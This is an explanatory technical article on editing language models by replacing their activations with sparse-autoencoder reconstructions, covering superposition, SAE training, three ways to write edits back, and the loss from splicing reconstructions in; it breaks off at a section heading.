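# Editing a trained model's behaviour by replacing its internal activations with sparse-autoencoder reconstructions

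## Activations, sparse autoencoders and the idea of an edit

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rebuilds the internal numbers of a larger network from a short list of learned parts. Researchers first trained SAEs on language models to look inside them. They can also use SAEs to change what a model does, by turning one part up, down or off and replacing the original numbers with the result while the model runs. This leaves the model's weights, the parameters set by training, unchanged. Other ways to alter a trained model's behaviour include rewording its prompt, fine-tuning it (further training on chosen examples), rewriting some of its weights, and adding a fixed vector to its internal numbers.

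### Activations and the residual stream

Most of the models discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector, called its embedding. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors. An activation is the vector the network computes for one token at one layer. Image models use patches of the picture instead of tokens.

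*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in a way that much SAE work relies on. Each block of a transformer contains an attention layer, which moves information from one token to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Each layer reads from the vector it receives by a matrix multiplication, computes something, and adds the result back to the vector. The running total, called the residual stream, equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. It is a few hundred numbers wide in small models and can be tens of thousands wide in large ones. Whatever a layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last block, the model converts the vector into a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities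 for the next token.

The residual stream is a convenient place to intervene. Software can pause the computation after layer 19, for example, replace a token's vector, and run the remaining layers from the new one. The change affects everything those layers compute for that token, and attention can carry it to later tokens. The site of the edit is the layer and token position where the software reads and replaces an activation. When the model writes a long answer, the software usually repeats the edit at each new token.

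The hard part of an edit is knowing which activations to change, not getting access to them. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* points out that an experimenter can record every neuron in the network, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input.

### Why single neurons make poor handles

A single neuron, meaning one entry of an MLP's activation, is often a poor unit to edit because it can respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They also mention a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called "polysemantic". Increasing the language-model neuron's activation to get more Korean text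 could also produce more citations. Single entries of the residual stream are even less meaningful, because rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues proposed a reason why a single neuron can respond to many concepts. They trained a tiny network to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were often present together, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, it fitted in extra ones as directions that were not quite perpendicular, which caused some interference. This arrangement is called superposition. If a language model does the same with its thousands of concepts, each concept has its own direction,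 but that direction spans many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated superposition only in toy networks, and said they did not know how much carried over to real ones.

Language models' training objective may be another cause of polysemantic neurons. Training minimises cross-entropy, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Bricken and colleagues imagine four equally common situations, each followed by its own token, and a model with one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only in the first situation, the model predicts that token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for a cross-entropy of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in the first two situations, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the cross-entropy is ln 2,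 or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires in two situations. The comparison is often expressed as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the cross-entropy and amounts to the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. The perplexity is 2.28 when the neuron fires in one situation and 2 when it fires in two. Bricken and colleagues had tried to train models without polysemantic neurons by forcing very few neurons to be active at once, but the neurons stayed polysemantic, so the researchers instead decomposed the model's activations after training.

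### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns an activation *x* into a code *z*, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation of *x*:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

The code is much longer than the activation, but nearly all its entries are zero for any given token. Each entry $z_i$ is a latent (many papers call it a "feature"), and the vector $d_i$ it multiplies is its decoder direction. The sum $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, and $x - \hat{x}$ is the reconstruction error.

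Suppose an activation is (2, 1.1) and an SAE has zero biases and three latents, with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). If the encoder returns the code (2, 1, 0), the reconstruction is (2, 1) and the error is (0, 0.1). The simplest edit changes one latent. For example, raising the second latent from 1 to 4 changes the reconstruction to (2, 4). This leaves open whether the small error should also go back into the model.

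Training needs no labels. Engineers run the model on a large body of text, collect its activations, and adjust the SAE, and only the SAE, to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \lVert d_i\rVert_2\right]$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, an L1 penalty, rewards small codes, and λ sets the balance between them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) introduced this version, which multiplies each latent in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction. Otherwise, the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions.

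The function σ decides which latents survive, and three choices are common:

- ReLU sets negative values to zero and passes positive ones through.
- TopK keeps the *K* largest values for each input and sets the others to zero.
- JumpReLU passes a value through unchanged if it reaches a threshold that the SAE learns for that latent, and otherwise gives zero.

The L1 penalty usually used with ReLU makes the active latents smaller than they should be, a defect called shrinkage. TopK needs no penalty, since *K* already fixes how many latents are active. JumpReLU SAEs are usually trained with a penalty on the number of active latents rather than their size.

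People work out later what a latent stands for by looking at the texts on which it is most active. Another language model often writes the label.

### Sparsity and accuracy

L0 is the average number of non-zero latents per activation. A low L0 means short codes, which many researchers expect to be easier to interpret. Accuracy has its own measure, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which divides the squared reconstruction error by the variance of the activations around their mean $\bar{x}$:

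$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert_2^2}$$

An FVU of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and an SAE that always returned the average activation would have an FVU of 1. Using fewer active latents generally raises the FVU. Templeton and colleagues reported fewer than 300 active latents per token, out of up to 34 million, and at least 65% of the variance explained, which is an FVU of at most 0.35. Losing a third of the variance is a large error if the reconstructions will be put back into a model.

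Whether the reconstruction error matters depends on how later layers use the missing part, which FVU doesn't measure. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) therefore evaluates SAEs mainly by how much the model's cross-entropy rises when reconstructions replace the original activations.

### Choosing a site, and what probes can show

An SAE works at the site whose activations it was trained on, so the site must be chosen first. The residual stream holds what all earlier layers have accumulated, while the output of an attention layer or MLP holds only that component's contribution (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*). Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream halfway through their model. It is narrower than the MLP layer and so takes less compute to work with, and they expected the middle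 of the model to hold abstract concepts. Because the stream adds the layers' contributions together, they also hoped to capture concepts that several layers build jointly.

Layers after the edited site may add to the same concept, which can limit the edit's effect. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that some latents from an SAE at layer 19 of Meta's Llama-3-8B steered the model reliably, while others that looked similar did little or nothing. It offers later-layer contributions as a possible explanation. In practice, researchers often choose the layer by intuition. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) developed their method on layer 32 of Google's Gemma-2-9b because they expected a layer in the second half to steer reasonably well. They then picked layer 17 arbitrarily to test whether the method also worked earlier in the model.

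Probes can help researchers choose a layer. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. Typically it multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. If a probe can tell from a layer's activations whether sentences outside its training data are in French, that layer contains the information in an easily readable form. Repeating this test at every layer shows where the information appears. Jørgensen and Hansen regard the SAE as a large set of probes without labels. They supply the labels by checking which latents are active on forum posts that users had tagged with a topic such as baseball.

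A probe can read information that the model doesn't use. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate how misleading this can become with a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues (2024), which a made-up activation of three numbers (*a*, *b*, *c*) reproduces. Suppose *a* and *c* are both 1 when the correct answer is yes and −1 when it is no, *b* is always 0, and the later layers compute 3*b* + *c* and answer yes if the total is positive. A probe on *a* is always right, but the later layers don't use *a*, so deleting it doesn't change the answer. Suppose an experimenter then edits the activation along a direction that mixes *a* and *b* equally, copying the value from a "no" sentence into a "yes" sentence. Both *a* and *b* fall by 1, the total drops from 1 to −2, and the answer flips. The edit worked by changing *b*, which never affects the answer in normal use, and left the real signal in *c* untouched.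 The result still looks like proof that the model stores its answer along the edited direction.

An edit can thus succeed for the wrong reason, which matters mainly to someone who wants to explain the behaviour rather than just change it. Deleting something the model uses may also have no visible effect, because the model computes the same thing by another route.

For a few concepts, Templeton and colleagues subtracted the activations on negative examples from those on positive ones and tried to steer the model with the resulting direction. In most cases the model's behaviour did not change as expected, even where increasing the activation of an SAE latent for the same concept had worked. However, they had only a handful of examples per concept and did not claim that such directions fail in general.

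### From the first SAEs to Golden Gate Claude

In 1997 Bruno Olshausen and David Field published work on sparse codes of this type as a model of how the visual cortex represents images. Researchers began using them to edit language models in the autumn of 2023.

In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues released *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, a study of two small Pythia models. One of their latents was active only on certain apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the score of a following "s". For a more demanding edit, they had the model complete a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone. They recorded the latents from a version with Vanessa in place of Bob, then copied some of those values into the run with Bob to see how close the model's predictions would get to the ones for Vanessa. They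 needed to change fewer latents than principal components (the directions of greatest variance) to get equally close. However, their sparser SAEs reconstructed the activations less well and never got as close to the target.

Bricken and colleagues followed in October by decomposing the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer into 4,096 latents. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one of these latents was active. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Holding it at its highest observed value after a prompt that counted from 1 to 10 shifted the continuation towards Arabic script. These results were better evidence that the model used the latent than its activity alone. The SAE was trained only on activations, without information about their effect on the output, so it could have picked up patterns in the text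 that the model did not use.

Both studies used very small models. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. One of those that did fire responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text. When the researchers clamped this latent to ten times its normal maximum, meaning that they held it at that value whatever the input, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Clamping a latent for code errors to a high value made the model report an error in a correct program, and clamping it to a negative value made the model predict the output that a faulty program would have given without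 its bug.

Anthropic then put the bridge version online for 24 hours. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that, when asked how to spend ten dollars, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When the programmer Simon Willison (2024) asked it for pelican names, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate". Anthropic called the change "precise" and "surgical", and distinguished it from both prompting and fine-tuning. Those words fairly describe the intervention, which altered one latent out of millions, but they fit the behaviour less well, because the bridge turned up in answers to most questions, relevant or not. Templeton and colleagues wanted to test whether their latents had the effects that their labels implied, not to build the best steering tool, and they said that they had not rigorously compared the method with other ways of steering a model.

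## Three ways to write an edit back into the model

Changing a latent changes only the SAE's code, so the edit doesn't affect the model until it is written back into the activation that the next layer reads. Researchers do this in three ways. Full replacement passes on the decoded code alone. An error-preserving edit passes on the decoded code plus the reconstruction error. Additive steering skips the encoding and decoding and adds a fixed vector to the activation. Papers call all three "steering", although the same model can respond differently to each.

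In the formulas below, $z'$ is the edited code, $e = x - \hat{x}(z)$ is the reconstruction error, and $x'$ is the activation that the next layer receives. The other symbols are as defined earlier.

### Full replacement

The software encodes the activation, changes the code, decodes it and puts the result in place of the original:

$$x' = \hat{x}(z') = b_{dec} + \sum_i z'_i\, d_i$$

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) edit four language models this way in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the same method in *Towards LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering* to try to make Google's Gemma-2-2B give safer, fairer and more truthful answers. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) applies it to the speech-recognition model Whisper, which sometimes transcribes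 words that nobody spoke.

Full replacement changes the model even when no latents are edited, because the reconstruction is not exact. Comparing the edited model with the original therefore measures the combined effect of the edit and of losing the reconstruction error. Delisle and Tan (2026) measure these effects separately in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. Their splice cost is Karvonen's measure, the rise in cross-entropy when unedited reconstructions replace the activations. They then measure a latent's importance as the further rise when they set that latent to zero with the SAE already in place.

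### The error-preserving edit

Here the software computes the error before it touches the code, and adds it back at the end:

$$x' = \hat{x}(z') + e$$

Jørgensen and Hansen use this form, and so does most of Anthropic's work on steering, according to *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods. If the code stays the same, the two parts add up to exactly $x$ and the model's behaviour doesn't change, so the unmodified model is a fair baseline. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues use this baseline in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), where they clamp a latent related to refusals in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini.

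Some researchers use both forms for different purposes. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, study models that control robots. They insert unedited reconstructions to check whether an SAE is good enough, and switch to error-preserving edits to find out what individual latents do. They write the edit as

$$x' = x + \hat{x}(z') - \hat{x}(z),$$

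which is the same thing, since $e = x - \hat{x}(z)$.

### Additive steering

Additive steering uses the SAE only as a source of directions. After choosing a latent $f$, the experimenter adds a multiple of its decoder direction to the activation:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_f$$

A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative one suppresses it. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which accompanies a set of SAEs for the Qwen models, presents this as a common form of steering. It also takes little compute. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) computes the vector in advance and stores it, so no SAE has to run while the model generates text. Because the vector is the same at every token, an engineer could build it into the model as a bias. Adding decoder directions also avoids the reconstruction error that sending the activation through the SAE could introduce, according to *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026).

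### How the three are related

An SAE's decoder is linear apart from its constant bias, and the bias cancels when one reconstruction is subtracted from another:

$$\hat{x}(z') - \hat{x}(z) = \sum_i (z'_i - z_i)\, d_i$$

Suppose the experimenter clamps latent $f$ to the value $a$ and leaves the other latents alone. Only one term of the sum is then different from zero. The three forms become:

- error-preserving edit: $x' = x + (a - z_f)\, d_f$
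- full replacement: $x' = x + (a - z_f)\, d_f - e$
- additive steering: $x' = x + \alpha\, d_f$

An error-preserving clamp is therefore additive steering with a coefficient that depends on the input. Full replacement adds the same multiple of the decoder direction and also subtracts the reconstruction error. This holds even if the encoder is nonlinear, because the derivation uses only the decoder. Some SAEs rescale each activation before encoding it and undo the rescaling afterwards. The added vector is then multiplied by that token's scale but still points along $d_f$.

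The identity makes an error-preserving clamp easy to compute because only the current value of $z_f$ is needed, not the whole reconstruction. With a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, a single row of the encoder is enough to compute that value. A TopK SAE requires more computation, since whether it keeps one latent depends on the values of all the others.

Clamping and adding have the same effect where the latent is inactive, because $z_f$ is zero there, but they differ where it is active. Clamping a latent to 5 raises it by 5 on a token where it was 0, but lowers it by 3 on a token where it was 8. A clamp meant to strengthen a concept can therefore weaken it in the passages most about that concept. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) avoids these changes of sign by adding a constant multiple of the decoder direction. Another option is to clamp only when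 the current value is below the target, which *AxBench* calls minimum clamping.

*AxBench* compared these choices on 500 concepts, at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept, and the benchmark combined the three ratings. Adding the decoder direction scored 0.165 on average, compared with 0.088 for clamping and 0.090 for minimum clamping. The gap was wide in the smaller model (0.177 against 0.063 at layer 10) and narrow at layer 31 of the larger one (0.140 against 0.120).

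This difference is larger than the identity would suggest, given that a typical latent is inactive on most tokens. One possible reason is that steered text soon turns to the concept, which activates the latent, so a clamp adds less and less while additive steering keeps adding the same amount. Another is that the clamping formula in *AxBench*, as printed, uses the value of $z_f$ before the activation function, which can be well below zero. If the software did the same, even a low target would have produced a large edit. That would fit the similar effects of weak and strong clamps, which *AxBench* reports as odd. The scores are therefore weak evidence against clamping itself.

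None of the three forms changes only one concept, because decoder directions overlap. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) points out that if two directions have length 1 and cosine similarity $c$, adding $\alpha$ times one also moves the activation by about $\alpha c$ along the other. With $\alpha = 10$ and a similarity of 0.3, this unintended movement is 3. Even if the experimenter changes a single entry of the code, re-encoding the edited activation with an SAE could give different values for many entries.

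### A worked example

For example, an SAE with two latents, no biases, and decoder directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) might encode the activation (3, 1, 0.5) as (2.8, 0.9). The reconstruction is then (2.8, 0.9, 0) and the error is (0.2, 0.1, 0.5). The error's length is 0.55, about 17% of the activation's length of 3.20.

| Edit to latent 1 | Full replacement | Error-preserving edit |
|---|---|---|
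| None | (2.8, 0.9, 0) | (3, 1, 0.5) |
| Switched off | (0, 0.9, 0) | (0.2, 1, 0.5) |
| Clamped to 10 | (10, 0.9, 0) | (10.2, 1, 0.5) |

In every row, the two results differ by the reconstruction error. Clamping latent 1 to 10 in the error-preserving form adds 10 − 2.8 = 7.2 times its decoder direction, so additive steering with α = 7.2 would give the same activation. With α = 10, it would give (13, 1, 0.5).

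Switching the latent off shows the drawback of each form. The error-preserving edit leaves 0.2 in the first coordinate, because the encoder returned 2.8 where the activation had 3. SAEs that suffer from shrinkage would regularly leave such a remainder. The 0.5 in the third coordinate also remains, and no edit of the code could change it, since neither decoder direction points that way. If that coordinate held part of the concept, the concept would partly survive. Full replacement removes both remainders, but it removes the third coordinate from every activation, including those where the model uses it for something else.

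Discarding the reconstruction error can hurt the model badly. One of Jin and colleagues' robot models went from completing 68% of its tasks to none when they inserted unedited reconstructions at a middle layer. Keeping the error protects the model but lets through whatever the SAE did not capture. This matters most for edits meant to remove something, since a small remainder of the old activation rarely interferes with adding a concept. In the example, the error makes up nearly half the length of the edited activation after latent 1 is turned off, but only about 5% after the clamp to 10.

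Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, test for leakage by replacing each activation with the average activation plus that input's reconstruction error. This removes the input-specific information that the SAE captured. They then compare the model's performance on a task with its performance with the average activation alone. If the model does better with the error added, the error contains information about the task that edits to the SAE's code cannot reach.

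### Operations on the code

Researchers change codes in several ways, and for each one the identity gives the vector that an error-preserving edit adds to the activation. Full replacement adds the same vector but also subtracts the reconstruction error.

| Operation | New value of latent *i* | Vector added |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp to *a* | $a$ | $(a - z_i)\,d_i$ |
| Scale by γ | $\gamma z_i$ | $(\gamma - 1)\,z_i\,d_i$ |
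| Switch off | 0 | $-z_i\,d_i$ |
| Copy from input *t* | $z_i^{t}$ | $(z_i^{t} - z_i)\,d_i$ |
| Keep only a set *S* | $z_i$ if *i* is in *S*, otherwise 0 | $-\sum_{i \notin S} z_i\,d_i$ |

**Scaling** multiplies latents by a factor, so a latent at zero stays at zero. It can strengthen or weaken a concept already present in the input but cannot introduce one, whereas clamping can activate a Golden Gate Bridge latent on a question about money. Jin and colleagues scale chosen latents by a factor that can be zero, between zero and one, or larger than one. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) scales all the active latents of an image model by γ, decodes them, and subtracts the unscaled reconstruction. By the identity, this gives γ − 1 times the reconstruction without its bias, a vector that moves each image's activation further from the SAE's centre. The method needs no labels because it doesn't require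 choosing which latents matter.

**Switching off** a latent can have misleading effects, because its value may make sense only in combination with others. Delisle and Tan found that in many models most of the variance of the activations lies along a single direction, which SAEs often rebuild from dozens of latents. Each of these latents points only partly along that direction, and their components outside it cancel, so switching one latent off leaves some of the others' components uncancelled. In four models, removing only a latent's components outside the direction reproduced 88–100% of the rise in cross-entropy that came from removing the whole latent. The damage therefore came mostly from the broken cancellation, and is weak evidence about any concept the latent stands for. As a check, Delisle and Tan also replace a latent's value with one drawn at random from its usual values, either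 at every token or only where the latent is active.

**Copying** takes values from a second input, often one that differs from the first in a single respect. Makelov and colleagues start with the original activation, subtract the contributions of some of its active latents, and add those of some latents active on the second input. They compare the result with that of inserting the second input's entire activation. They also count the latents changed and measure the size of the edit, because an edit with no limits could always succeed.

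Copying every latent from a second input into the first does not fully reproduce the second input's activation. An error-preserving edit keeps the first input's reconstruction error, and full replacement omits the second input's error. This may be why the sparser SAEs of Cunningham and colleagues fell short in the name-swapping test.

He et al. find latents that are active on examples of the desired behaviour but never on examples of the opposite, and raise each by a multiple of its average value. They also switch off latents with the reverse pattern.

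**Keeping only selected latents** can also improve a steering vector. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) collect activations on positive and negative examples of a concept, such as sycophancy. They keep the latents whose average values differ most between the two groups, set the rest to zero, decode, and add back the reconstruction error. They then compute a vector from these cleaned activations, for instance the difference between the two groups' averages, and use it for additive steering. Because the error is added back, the cleaning removes only noise that the SAE captured in its latents, and any average difference in error between the groups still enters the vector.

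### Which tokens to edit

Jørgensen and Hansen edit every token, including the beginning-of-text marker. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) edits all tokens but the first. Duan adds the vector only at the final token of a short passage, and He et al. edit only the last token's activation.

The first token needs care because its activation is often far larger than the others, and many attention heads in later tokens read from it by default. Delisle and Tan report that a single direction accounts for 97% of the variance in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, but only 3% when they leave out the first position. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stays at 99.7% even without that position, so skipping the first token does not work for every model.

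Another choice is whether to edit the activations at the prompt's tokens. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) adds its vector at every prompt token, including the tokens that mark chat turns, and at every generated token. Attention then carries the changes to the prompt's activations into the answer. If only the generated tokens are edited, the model processes the prompt normally. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) tried both and chose to steer only during generation.

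An edit can also be applied only where the latent is active. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes an earlier unlearning method that clamped a latent to a negative value where it was active and left it alone everywhere else. If the edit preserves the reconstruction error, the activations at the other tokens don't change. Under full replacement, they would still lose their reconstruction error unless the software skipped those tokens.

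### How strong to make the edit

A strength of 10 can mean very different things in different papers, because some SAEs have decoder directions of length 1 and others do not, and because latents differ in the values they normally reach. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* therefore multiplies the strength by the largest value the latent took during training. *AxBench* similarly tried clamps from 0.4 to 100 times a latent's maximum. Bhalla and colleagues set the edited latent to a multiple of the largest latent value on the same token, so any multiple above 1 makes it the most active latent on that token, whatever the context.

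The effect of adding a fixed vector also depends on the length of the activation. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* gives an average activation length of 1,577 for prompt tokens and about 840 for generated tokens in a Qwen model. A vector of length 1,000 is therefore 63% as long as the average prompt activation and about 119% as long as the average generated one. One remedy is to scale the vector to the size of the residual stream. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* compared the two methods and found that scaled vectors got the best average ratings from a language model acting as judge, while fixed vectors more often produced large changes.

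To compare SAEs with other steering methods, Bhalla and colleagues measure how far each edit moves the activation, as a fraction of the activation's length. This puts all methods on one scale, but under full replacement the distance includes the SAE's reconstruction error. In the worked example, that error alone would move the activation by 17% of its length.

Most researchers find the strength by trial and error. O'Brien and colleagues noticed that Phi-3 Mini's answers usually began to change when they clamped a latent above 10. After testing several values on 250 prompts, they settled on 10 as a compromise and 12 for uses where refusing unsafe requests matters most. The usable range can be narrow. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) clamped one latent to lower and lower values while the model answered a multiple-choice question about biology. The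 model's confidence in the correct answer began to fall between −10 and −15, and by about −20 it assigned more than 99% probability to a wrong answer. Accuracy on unrelated questions stayed steady down to −30.

Such a range may not work for other latents. Jørgensen and Hansen tried strengths from 100 to 575 in steps of 25 and chose the best for each latent. To avoid inflating the score, they used some of the responses to pick the strength and calculated the score on the others.

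## What the model loses when reconstructions are inserted without any edit

Every edit by full replacement discards the reconstruction error, which error-preserving edits keep. To measure the damage from this alone, researchers insert the reconstruction without changing the code and compare the model's predictions with its normal ones on the same text.

### Splice cost and loss recovered

The splice cost is the rise in the model's average cross-entropy:

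$$\text{splice cost} = CE_{splice} - CE_{clean}$$

Here $CE_{clean}$ is the loss of the unmodified model and $CE_{splice}$ is its loss with reconstructions in place, both in nats (natural-log units). If the reconstructions raise the loss by $c$, they multiply perplexity by $e^c$. For small $c$, this is an increase of about $100c$ percent, so a rise of 0.05 in loss raises perplexity by about 5%.

Many papers report loss recovered instead:

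$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{CE_{deleted} - CE_{splice}}{CE_{deleted} - CE_{clean}}$$

$CE_{deleted}$ is the loss when zeros replace the activation. A score of 1 means the reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged, and 0 means it raises the loss as much as zeros do.

This score makes most SAEs look better than they are. Setting the residual stream to zero wipes out everything the model has computed about the text up to that layer, so the deletion loss is very high. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that even a reconstruction that explains the model's behaviour very poorly can then score well. For example, Delisle and Tan measured a loss of 2.884 for Gemma-2-9B and 2.965 with reconstructions inserted. If deletion gave a loss of 12 (an illustrative figure), the SAE would recover (12 − 2.965) / (12 − 2.884), or 99% of the loss,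 even though perplexity rises by about 8%. With a deletion loss of 6, the score would drop to 97%, although the model's predictions would be the same.

Some researchers replace the activation with its average over the dataset instead of with zeros, as in *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026). The average usually does less harm, which makes the score stricter, so scores from the two baselines are not comparable.

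The zero baseline is still in use. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) uses it to evaluate a compressed SAE for Qwen2.5-3B, which has 293 times fewer learned decoder values than an ordinary SAE and keeps 84% of the ordinary SAE's loss recovered. If deleting the activations raised the loss by 9 nats, roughly as in the example above, the missing 16% would be at least 1.4 nats, and the model's perplexity would be more than four times its normal value.

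### The cost in training compute

Gao and colleagues proposed a more natural scale, the amount of pretraining compute needed to train a model with the same loss. In 2024 they trained an SAE with 16 million latents on the residual stream of OpenAI's GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through its layers. With the reconstructions inserted, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Measured against a baseline that replaces the activations with zeros, the same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss.

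The two figures can both be right because loss falls very slowly as training compute grows, so a small rise in loss can correspond to a large cut in compute. If loss were proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, for example, cutting compute by 90% would raise the loss by only 12%.

The estimate applies to one SAE at one layer, on passages of 64 tokens, and other SAEs could do better or worse. Two models with the same average loss can be good at different things, and a model that is missing part of each activation may fail differently from one that had less training, so the estimate doesn't mean that GPT-4 lost 90% of its knowledge.

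### Splice costs in nine language models

In November 2026, Delisle and Tan reported splice costs for nine models with between 70 million and 9 billion parameters. They placed each SAE at the middle layer, gave it four times as many latents as the activation has entries, and kept 64 latents active per token. They trained the SAEs on five million tokens of Wikipedia text and measured the cost on about 18,000 predictions per model. The last column below shows each cost as a rise in perplexity.

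| Model | Clean loss | Splice cost | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.958 | 0.081 | 8% |
| Pythia-70M | 4.540 | 0.176 | 19% |
| Pythia-160M | 3.953 | 0.159 | 17% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.190 | 0.108 | 11% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 0.238 | 27% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.725 | 0.089 | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.510 | 0.115 | 12% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.107 | 0.089 | 9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.884 | 0.080 | 8% |

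Larger models don't reliably lose less. Pythia-6.9B loses the most, about three times as much as Gemma-2-9B. Small differences in the table mean little, since each figure comes from a single SAE and the model families split text into tokens differently. The SAEs are fairly small, with 2,048 to 16,384 latents, so the models would probably lose less with wider ones trained on more text.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) predicts splice cost poorly. Qwen-2.5-7B has a higher splice cost than Gemma-2-9B, even though its FVU is 0.0004 and Gemma's is 0.067, about 180 times higher. This is partly because nearly all of the variance in Qwen's activations lies along one direction, which the SAE reconstructs almost perfectly. Excluding that direction from the calculation still doesn't rank the models by splice cost. The Pythia-70M SAE then has the smallest error of the nine, at 0.11, but the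 second-highest splice cost.

Reconstruction error better predicts how much inserting reconstructions raises the model's loss when comparisons are made within one model. Gao and colleagues varied the number of autoencoder latents while keeping the number of active ones fixed, and found that the increase in loss followed a power law in the squared error. This relationship did not hold when they changed the number of active latents after training.

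A 0.1 increase in loss from inserting an SAE is large next to the effect of a typical edit. Delisle and Tan switched off latents one at a time, excluding those that mainly rebuild the dominant direction. Switching off one of the 50 most important raised the loss by 0.005 to 0.025 on average, depending on the model. Inserting the SAE had already raised it by 5 to 48 times as much. Comparing the edited model with the original would therefore mostly measure the effect of inserting the SAE.

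### Changed predictions with the same average loss

The increase in average loss can also understate the damage from inserting reconstructions, because better predictions on some tokens offset worse ones on others. Suppose the reconstructions raise the probability of the correct token from 0.4 to 0.5 in one sentence and lower it from 0.5 to 0.4 in another. The average loss stays the same, although both predictions have changed.

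The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence counts such changes. It compares the original model's probability $p(t)$ for each possible next token $t$ with the probability $q(t)$ after the replacement:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_t p(t)\,\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

The result is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. If each sentence in the example has just two possible next tokens, the average KL divergence is about 0.02.

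Ognev and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each of four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Each SAE had 32,768 latents, with 128 active, and was placed about 85% of the way through the model's layers. The SAEs recovered between 93.7% and 97.4% of the loss, but the KL divergence was between 0.19 and 0.40.

Their main proposal, a single set of latents shared by all four models, affects the two measures differently. For Qwen3-1.7B, switching from the separate SAE to the shared one lowered loss recovered only from 97.4% to 95.8%, but it raised the KL divergence by two thirds, from 0.186 to 0.309. A researcher who looked only at loss recovered could easily treat the two SAEs as interchangeable.

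### The Gemma Scope releases

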